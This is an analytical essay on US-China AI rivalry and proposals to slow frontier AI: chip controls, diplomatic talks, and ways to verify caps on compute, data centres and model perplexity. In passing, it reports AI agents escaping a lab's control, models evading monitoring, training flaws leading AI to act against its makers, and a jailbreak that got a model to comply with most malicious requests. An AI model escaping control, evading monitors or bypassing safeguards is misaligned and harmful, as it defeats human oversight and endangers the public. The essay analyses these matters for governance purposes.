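In May 2026 Anthropic explained the plan by imagining two versions of 2028. In the one it hopes for, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American lab made an advance as large as Mythos that year, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this lead would give democracies time to set the rules for AI and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

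In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts its models to use faster than America does its own, so its military and security services gain more from AI than America's do. Chinese companies also sell cheap data centres to much of the developing world.

Anthropic argues that a close race would also weaken safety testing and regulation, and that Chinese labs already take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests. When American government researchers tried a common technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

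These figures are a good reason to want Chinese labs to be more careful, but it isn't clear that a larger American lead would make them so. A lab falling further behind may take more risks to catch up. The lead would improve safety mainly by letting American labs slow down, and Anthropic doesn't say when they should. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, and Anthropic doesn't say how large a lead would be enough for America to start bargaining.

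### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would steadily increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out until, ideally, the whole world had joined. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

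China could join in theory, but its leaders would first have to change how they govern. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic cites the Chinese government's surveillance in Xinjiang as an example of it. Amodei doesn't propose talks with China's leaders in the meantime. His offer is more likely to attract countries choosing between American and Chinese technology.

Amodei proposes a domestic rule that would let the government block a model's release if independent tests found an unacceptable risk from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. The rule would apply whatever China was doing. But a company might still use an unreleased model to build its successor, unless the law also covered internal use. In June Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary "relatively soon", but he warned against acting before the evidence justified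 it.

### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to combine the two aims. Seven of the 23 recommendations in its 2026 report would extend the American lead, and two would prepare for cooperation with China and other countries.

IFP estimates America's lead over China at about eight months. It cites an industry estimate that blocking distillation would add about seven more, and thinks tighter chip controls would add several. It says the lead could exceed two years in the best case, which would require the chip controls to add at least nine months. That is possible if each tenfold increase in America's compute advantage adds about as many months as the last. America now has about ten times China's compute and is eight months ahead, so a hundredfold advantage might add another eight months, and IFP thinks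 the compute advantage could grow well beyond a hundredfold. But every measure would have to work, and the theft of a single model could wipe out most of the gain.

Even a two-year lead would only delay the arrival of dangerous AI in China. IFP estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold each year. At that rate, in about two years China could train a model that now needs a hundred times its present compute, even if it got no new chips. Chinese companies would then face the same risks as American ones, and an AI that escaped from either country could do harm in both.

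IFP therefore wants the two governments to write shared guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and to discuss how each could check what the other is doing. It cites as a precedent the safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments show that companies in both countries will make similar promises, but they were voluntary and don't show that either government will accept limits.

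IFP's definition of "pacing" might make it easier to accept. Governments and companies would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that reached one would have incentives to move people and compute to safety work or to deploying existing AI. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

The same report urges American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese lab executives, regulators and computer systems. A good argument for this is that America couldn't rely on an agreement without some way of noticing a breach. But a Chinese official reading the report would find espionage, chip controls and cooperation in a single programme.

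### Export controls as leverage

IFP's figures show how much room there is to tighten the controls. America has 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power, but only about ten times as much compute to use. IFP attributes the difference to four channels:

- Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in chips that Washington has not approved.
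- Foreign factories may make chips for companies that are fronts for Chinese buyers.
- Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Closing these channels could give America leverage in two ways. America could warn China that it will fall further behind unless it accepts limits, much as the threat of American shipbuilding led Japan to accept a smaller fleet in 1922. Or America could offer to relax the controls in return for limits. This offer would work only if China believed that accepting limits would get it more chips. Anthropic and IFP both recommend tighter controls, but neither says which controls America should lift or what it should ask for in exchange.

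America has already given away some of this leverage by approving H200 sales to China, with no known limit on Chinese AI in return. Beijing has also remained reluctant to buy the chip. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". But any agreement would have to be signed by the Chinese government, which for now seems willing to put up with a shortage.

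Supporters of the controls also disagree about how much more leverage America could gain. IFP thinks tighter controls could increase America's compute advantage to well over a hundredfold, while Anthropic cites a study that estimates an advantage of roughly 11 times if Washington further restricts China's access. The two estimates may measure different things. If IFP is right, America might do better to wait before negotiating, but waiting would gain it little under the lower estimate because it already has most of the advantage it can get.

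### How a slowdown looks from Beijing

An equal slowdown would seem unfair to the country that was behind. If America were eight months ahead and both countries halved the speed of their research, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. A complete freeze would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. China would do better under a ceiling that neither country could pass, because America would reach it first and have to wait while China caught up.

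Chinese officials also know what the people asking for a slowdown have said before. Anthropic wrote in May about locking in a long American lead. In June Amodei hoped that his coalition could "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression, and in September he called for a slowdown. These positions are consistent, since someone can fear both dictatorship and uncontrolled AI, but Beijing would also expect to hear them from someone who wanted to win the race and then stop it.

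China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow down, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

This still left room for some limits, such as the human involvement in self-improving models that Xue Lan called for. Beijing seems to object more to slowing down while it is behind than to safety rules in general. It has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons, refusing for years to join American and Russian arms control talks because its arsenal was much smaller.

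### The first talks, in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks of advanced AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, which Washington had said beforehand it would not negotiate. Neither side wanted to change what the other complained about, and they held no second round before President Biden left office.

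In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two leaders had publicly accepted a limit on AI. But they did not define human control, provide any way to check it, or cover any other kind of weapon. The promise required no change in American policy, which already kept humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both sides also had little reason to cheat, because a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake would endanger its owner as much as its enemy.

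### From Beijing to the calls for a slowdown

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed a "Board of Trade" to lower tariffs on some goods. They did not reach an agreement on H200 chip sales, and the two countries had no formal dialogue on AI until September.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP puts the number of signatures at more than 1,300, compared with 1,134 in an earlier count.

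The employees asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown. They didn't say who should decide when to use it or how much danger would justify it. IFP points out that such a general request could cover many different policies. That made the letter easier to sign, but it gave diplomats nothing specific to propose to China.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Trump refused the next day. An American negotiator therefore couldn't offer China a slowdown, even though the heads of three competing American companies said they wanted one.

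### The September agreement

On 20 September, after weekend talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a smaller step, a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. A consultant quoted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) thought other countries might copy the idea.

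Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

A channel for warning each other about AI incidents could be useful even to countries that are racing. If escaped agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the American government was responsible and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that, and neither country would have to slow its AI development to give one.

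Sending the warning could still be embarrassing, because a government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and it might reveal what the system could do. Officials will be tempted to decide that an incident isn't serious enough to report, so the definition of an incident matters a lot. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

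Regular meetings might matter as much as the communication channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. An official is more likely to believe a warning from someone they have dealt with before.

The announcements contained no limits on what either country could build or how fast. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

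### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the US and China to share methods for testing AI and alerts about serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow down. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, said at the same event that cooperation might not solve every problem but that no problem could be solved without it. Sharing test methods could make a later agreement easier to reach, since governments that measure danger differently would struggle to agree on a limit. It could also help a rival improve its models, so both sides may keep their best tests to themselves.

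Trump had softened a little by then. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none. He was wrong about China, which since 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. Those rules deal largely with political content and wouldn't do much to prevent people from losing control of AI, but they show that Beijing is willing to delay its companies' releases.

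Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention such an agreement. The two governments had already described their earlier talks differently in official statements from September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

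| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in New York, 20 September | America proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security | The two sides discussed issues "relating to AI" |
| Name of the technology, 25–26 September | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | The official statement calls it "AI" |
| Military AI, 19–20 November | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

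The name is trivial, but it shows that Washington can announce an agreement that Beijing doesn't follow even in writing. The difference over military AI is more serious because Xi's words could refer to any AI, and a general wish for human control doesn't commit China to anything on weapons.

Bessent's own versions also differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then later in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had at least published it.

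It isn't clear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there, so the two governments may count that discussion as the exchange. By early December there was no public sign of a separate session, a shared test or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

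### Did America's lead bring China to the table?

Bessent has said that the United States can hold these talks because it is ahead. But it was also ahead when the Geneva talks failed. Werner put China about a year behind in August 2024, and IFP now puts it about eight months behind. These talks have gone further than the Geneva talks did, even though the gap is smaller. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially with different presidents and different measures of the lead, but they don't support the idea that China becomes more willing to negotiate as it falls further behind.

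China has long resisted talks in areas where it considers itself the weaker side. Some of its advisers think this is changing for AI, now that Chinese labs are producing good models. If so, China is talking partly because it has caught up. The model by Roussel and colleagues is consistent with this, since in it a state that is far behind has little to lose by cheating on a pause.

Some evidence supports Bessent's view too. Mythos was an American advance, and the alarm it caused in Beijing gave Chinese officials good reason to want contact with the leading country. But the same alarm can make a government spend more on catching up. The escaped agents at OpenAI gave both governments a reason to talk that was unrelated to who was ahead.

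America has been able to press its lead without ending the talks. Xi agreed to the dialogue less than three weeks after American agencies made their accusations about distillation. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still met Trump three days later. In 2024, by contrast, a dispute over such restrictions stalled the Geneva talks.

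Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would slow either country's AI development. China can accept a warning channel even though it resents the chip controls, because it gives up little by doing so. It would give up much more by agreeing to hold back its best AI companies, and nobody has tested whether Beijing would consider that while Washington kept tightening the controls.

### Conditions for slowing down

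A country that plans to negotiate later can look exactly like one that plans to win. Both try to extend their lead, and both can always say that a slightly larger lead would bring a better deal. Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China terms until America was certain to win, when the race would be nearly over. The American government could show that it wasn't just trying to win by saying publicly what would make it slow down.

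The United States could promise to slow down once its lead over China reached a certain size, such as 12 months. China would then know that the United States would not keep accelerating as China fell further behind. But the promise would depend on an estimate of the lead, which both sides could manipulate. China could hide its best models to make the lead look larger, and American companies that wanted to keep going could insist that it was smaller.

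A condition based on danger would be harder for China to manipulate, because it would depend on America's own systems. IFP's illustrative thresholds include an AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, and a series of incidents in which misbehaving AI causes more than a set amount of harm. But IFP says it isn't asking the government or companies to commit to any particular guidelines. Crossing a threshold would lead them to consider moving resources away from automated research, so a government could follow the advice in full and never slow down.

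The government would also have to say what China would get. It could offer to relax specific chip controls while China kept to specific limits, and restore them if China cheated. Many supporters of the controls would dislike this, because China would keep the chips it had already received if the deal collapsed. But if America isn't willing to relax any of the controls, they are a way of staying ahead and not much use in a negotiation.

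America could make its offer more believable by giving up a little of its lead first. It might delay each of its most advanced models for a month of safety testing and invite China to do the same. If China refused, America would lose about a month of an eight-month lead in released models but learn something about Beijing's intentions.

By these standards, the American government is not yet following a policy of leading and then negotiating. It is extending its lead and talking about accidents, but it hasn't said under what conditions it would slow down or what it would want in return for relaxing its controls. China hasn't done so either. Each government would also want some way to verify the other's slowdown before relying on its promise.

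## What could an agreement limit, and could rivals check that it was kept?

Whether one government can verify another's AI slowdown depends on what their agreement limits. It could cap the compute used to train a model, the number of chips each country holds, the electricity its data centres draw, the use of AI in AI research, or the capabilities of the finished models. Inspectors can count chips and data centres because they are physical objects, but these are only inputs. Governments worry about the models' capabilities, which are much harder to measure from outside.

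### What a large training run looks like from outside

Developers measure training compute in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, a threshold that American lawmakers have used to identify the largest models. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10^21, so the company needs about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

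A site that size is hard to hide, but a later model could reach the same ability with a smaller site. The table shows how the same 100-day run would shrink at Aschenbrenner's threefold rate of improvement and at IFP's tenfold rate.

| Years from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips, 40 megawatts | 29,000 chips, 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 9,600 chips, 14 megawatts | 2,900 chips, 4 megawatts |
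| 2 | 3,200 chips, 4.5 megawatts | 290 chips, 0.4 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,100 chips, 1.5 megawatts | 29 chips, 0.04 megawatts |

At the faster rate, a model that needs an industrial site today would need a few racks of equipment in three years. Faster chips would further reduce the number of racks.

Developers at the frontier usually use their efficiency gains to build better models, so their sites keep growing. But their training runs can be smaller than outsiders expect. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. An agreement that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed all of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

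### A cap on training compute

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unregulated. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last decades.

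DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would forbid even a training run of that size. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They accept that their plan would give up the American lead, cost industry a great deal and sacrifice some useful AI.

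The low limit makes inspection harder. A run of 10^24 operations over 100 days needs only about 290 chips, which would draw about 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary office building. The draft therefore also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s could finish a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years for one of 10^24.

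Two years of tenfold improvement would erase that margin, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms and into ways to evade the monitoring. A compute cap alone would slow the growth of training runs but leave developers free to find methods that need less compute, train on stronger models' outputs, or run finished models for longer on each problem.

### A cap on data centres

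Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposes a much simpler deal in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Continuations. The United States and China would agree to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each can build. He argues that AI able to improve itself will need huge amounts of new capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably.

To check the limit, Wenger proposes a system based on nuclear inspections. Each country would declare its large data centres, which satellites can find by their size, power supply and heat. Inspectors would account for processors and memory, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium, and visit sites at short notice. A cap on power would probably be the easiest of these limits to check.

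The cap would also leave much AI development untouched, and would mainly prevent the next jump in scale. It applies only to new capacity, and Wenger gives no figure for it. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt runs about 710,000 chips, which could do 10^26 operations in about four days. A country could also install more efficient chips in its existing buildings, or move computing power from customers to researchers.

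Wenger thinks a slowdown would pay for itself, because businesses are years away from making full use of existing models and labs are spending ever more for smaller returns. He expects share prices to fall but would rather they fall now than after more borrowing. China might still object that an equal cap on new construction would preserve America's lead in existing capacity. Wenger would let countries that are far behind build more, but he doesn't extend that exception to China.

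A cap on chips would be more precise than a cap on power, because it could weight each chip by its performance. It would slow both training and research, since experiments need chips too. But like a power cap, it would miss improvements in algorithms, and it would depend on accurate records of who owns the chips. Those records already have large gaps. By one commentary's estimate, $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At MIRI's price of roughly $31,000 per H100, that would be about 320,000 H100s, enough for eleven simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. The real number is probably smaller, since newer chips and smuggled ones cost more.

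### A cap on measured ability

OpenAI's leaders would limit what models can do instead of what goes into them. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

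Pachocki wants developers to commit to keeping log-perplexity above an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They might meet that condition by finding a replacement for what they do now, which is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

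Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would allow the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They also addressed the proposal to labs, so governments would have to make it bind Chinese companies as well.

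An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, the model's score stays the same and the limit still applies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since better efficiency accounts for much of the recent acceleration.

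#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But he found three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems or writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

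His second objection is that a lab could easily get around the limit by making its loss look worse without making its model less useful. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

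OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress over those years.

A limit on perplexity might still slow AI down considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take almost two years under a cap. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, so a cap may slow progress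 by half at most.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per fragment. If two models are equally good at predicting a word, and the total loss for that word is 2, a model that splits it into two fragments has a loss of 1 per fragment, while one that splits it into four has a loss of 0.5. Measuring loss per letter would fix this, but both models would also have to be tested on the same text, one that neither company had used in training.

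A lab could also submit a weaker model for testing and hide its best one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats proving that a test result is authentic as a separate problem from finding chips. A limit on models' abilities therefore needs some control over compute, because inspectors would otherwise have no way to know whether they had seen every model.

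### A limit on automated AI research

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could support Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones.

A delay of that kind would directly slow the process that could turn a small lead into a large one. If each generation of models took four months to build and every company then waited two months before using it for research, the cycle would take six months instead of four. The delay would not slow human researchers or older models. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as research, since the same agent might both fix routine bugs and improve training methods.

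Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of a company's research done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures come from internal records, so outsiders need access to those records to check them.

Evaluators from METR had that kind of access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic are both American, and Anthropic had invited the assessment. A Chinese inspector would meet far more resistance. But METR saw the evidence that readers couldn't, and an international inspectorate could work the same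 way, examining a great deal and reporting only whether a company had kept to the limit.

### Several imperfect checks

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the central difficulty of verification is showing a rival that a country is keeping the rules without giving away its most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check compliance with several possible agreements. It starts from pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to make its conclusions more robust.

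No single check would be enough, so most plans use several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification and warns that badly combined methods could create new weaknesses. The table lists the main kinds of check and how close each is to being usable.

| Check | What it could establish | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
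| Chip supply records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Makers and sellers have records, but no shared international register exists |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Usable now for large sites, much less so for small ones |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Mostly needs a legal right of entry and trained staff |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Whether they are training a forbidden model | Needs development and testing against tampering |
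| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a project or line of research is secret | Usable now, but sources would need protection from their own governments |

Supply records are a promising place to start because few companies can make advanced chips. An inspector could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later confirm where it is. Chips made before the agreement are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, electricity use, public information and inspections.

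Even inside a data centre, inspectors can't tell what a chip has been doing by examining it, because the chip carries no trace of its past work. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can test a sample of uranium to learn how enriched it is. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses nuclear inspectors' tools one by one for use on AI.

Inspectors at a data centre would first try to tell whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. A large pretraining run has thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small separate groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, checking how chips exchange data will become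 less useful.

Another method is to have the developer keep a detailed record of all the work its chips do. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen pieces of that work on computers they trust and see whether the results match. If 1% of the pieces were false, checking only 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method can't reveal work on undeclared chips, so it depends on the supply records.

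Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors constant physical access to the chips, because that could start before better tools are ready. Later, they want chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitors, which would allow more kinds of harmless use with fewer visits. Governments would have to be sure that rivals couldn't use these monitors to steal models or shut down a data centre.

Insiders may be the best source of information about secret research, which can leave little physical evidence. A forbidden project would need skilled researchers, and inspectors could interview them, under agreed protections, about their work. But a few loyal people could keep a small project secret, and replacing human researchers with AI would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

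If five checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and failed independently, at least one would expose it 83% of the time. In practice, the checks might fail together. A project using unrecorded chips in a small building could escape the supply records, the satellites and the inspectors. Another method of finding large buildings would therefore add less than a better way of finding missing chips.

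### Anthropic's conditions and the sceptics

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and they would need to decide in advance what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks one company stopping alone would achieve much less.

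Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations), supports Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understated how hard it would be to act on it. Several of his objections come from Anthropic's own report, including that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the inspections and trust behind earlier treaties took decades to build.

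Neither problem rules out a first agreement on the largest data centres. Governments can already find these, and MIRI's plan phases in its restrictions. An early, limited deal would also give researchers time to develop the tools for a stricter one. But it would have to come soon, since falling compute requirements will let developers do more of the dangerous work at small sites.

Goldstein also argues that verification would have to cover everyone who could build advanced AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes the same point from China, noting that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups are working on AI. Most of them could not assemble even 2,900 chips, let alone 29,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developers would probably need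 a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore start without the others and use that time to bring them in.

Goldstein also objects that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply. He says total computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production. Both facts could help inspectors. If capacity quadruples every year, chips made before an agreement will provide only a quarter of the total after one year and a sixteenth after two. Inspectors who recorded every new chip would soon account for most of the world's computing power, although the older chips would still be enough for many large training runs. Inspectors would also need to cover China's growing chip industry.

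Goldstein's last objection is that Anthropic's report never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to cooperate except to reduce America's advantage. The Fudan analysis shows similar suspicion on the Chinese side. It points out that Anthropic published its call three days after filing to go public, and that a pause would make it harder for new companies to compete. It also notes that American companies are putting their models on classified military networks, which foreign inspectors could not expect to enter.

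Military sites are a serious problem for any agreement. One solution would be to let inspectors count the chips entering these sites without seeing how the chips are used. Each government would then know how much computing power was outside the agreement and could set a limit on it, but it would have to assume that the other was using all of that power for forbidden work.

The best answer to the sceptics is that the two countries can verify an agreement without trusting each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes this case, and an article in Lawfare concludes that checking AI agreements is possible but "not trivial". That seems right for large sites and declared chips, but the sceptics have the stronger case on small sites and secret research. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium could suit both countries but accept that poor verification might make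 one unworkable.

### How much cheating can an agreement tolerate?

An agreement can survive some cheating if inspectors find it before it changes who is ahead. Whether they find it in time depends on how quickly a secret project progresses and how far behind it starts.

Suppose both countries freeze their AI development while America is eight months ahead, and China starts a secret project. If the project moves at a quarter of the normal pace because it has fewer chips and people, it needs 32 months to reach the American level. Suppose also that inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month.

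| Speed of the secret project, compared with normal research | Months needed to make up the lead | Chance that inspectors find it by then |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 32 | 97% |
| The same | 8 | 57% |
| 2.5 times as fast | 3.2 | 29% |

Inspections that would almost certainly expose a slow project would usually miss one that automated research had made ten times faster. In Gan's example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reached 32%. By that standard, the inspections would deter the first two projects but not quite the third. Any agreement would therefore need either to restrict automated research or to take effect before AI could do most of the research.

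Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other country to respond. If the United States needed two months to confirm a violation and restart its own work, inspectors would have to find the fastest project in its first 1.2 months, and their chance of doing so would fall to about 12%. The United States could shorten that delay by keeping its researchers and computers ready to resume, but Beijing might see those preparations as a plan to break the agreement.

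America could tolerate more cheating than China could. With an eight-month lead, America could overlook a Chinese project that gained three months and still be five months ahead. If America cheated by the same amount, China would fall 11 months behind. China would therefore have good reason to demand strict inspections of American data centres, and America would have far more sites to open to inspectors because it has most of the chips.

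## Could nations build advanced AI together, as they built the International Space Station?

Some writers want rival countries to build their most advanced AI in a single project. Each country would then have people inside the project and could see much of what the others were doing. The United States and Russia have shared the International Space Station this way since 1998, even after Russia invaded Ukraine.

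### How the space station works

In 1984 President Reagan ordered NASA to build a permanent space station and invited Europe, Japan and Canada to join. Nine years later NASA had spent billions of dollars without launching any part of the station, and the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the programme. The Clinton administration then brought in Russia, which had run space stations for two decades but had very little money. American officials also wanted to keep Russia's rocket engineers employed, because they feared that other countries would hire them to build missiles.

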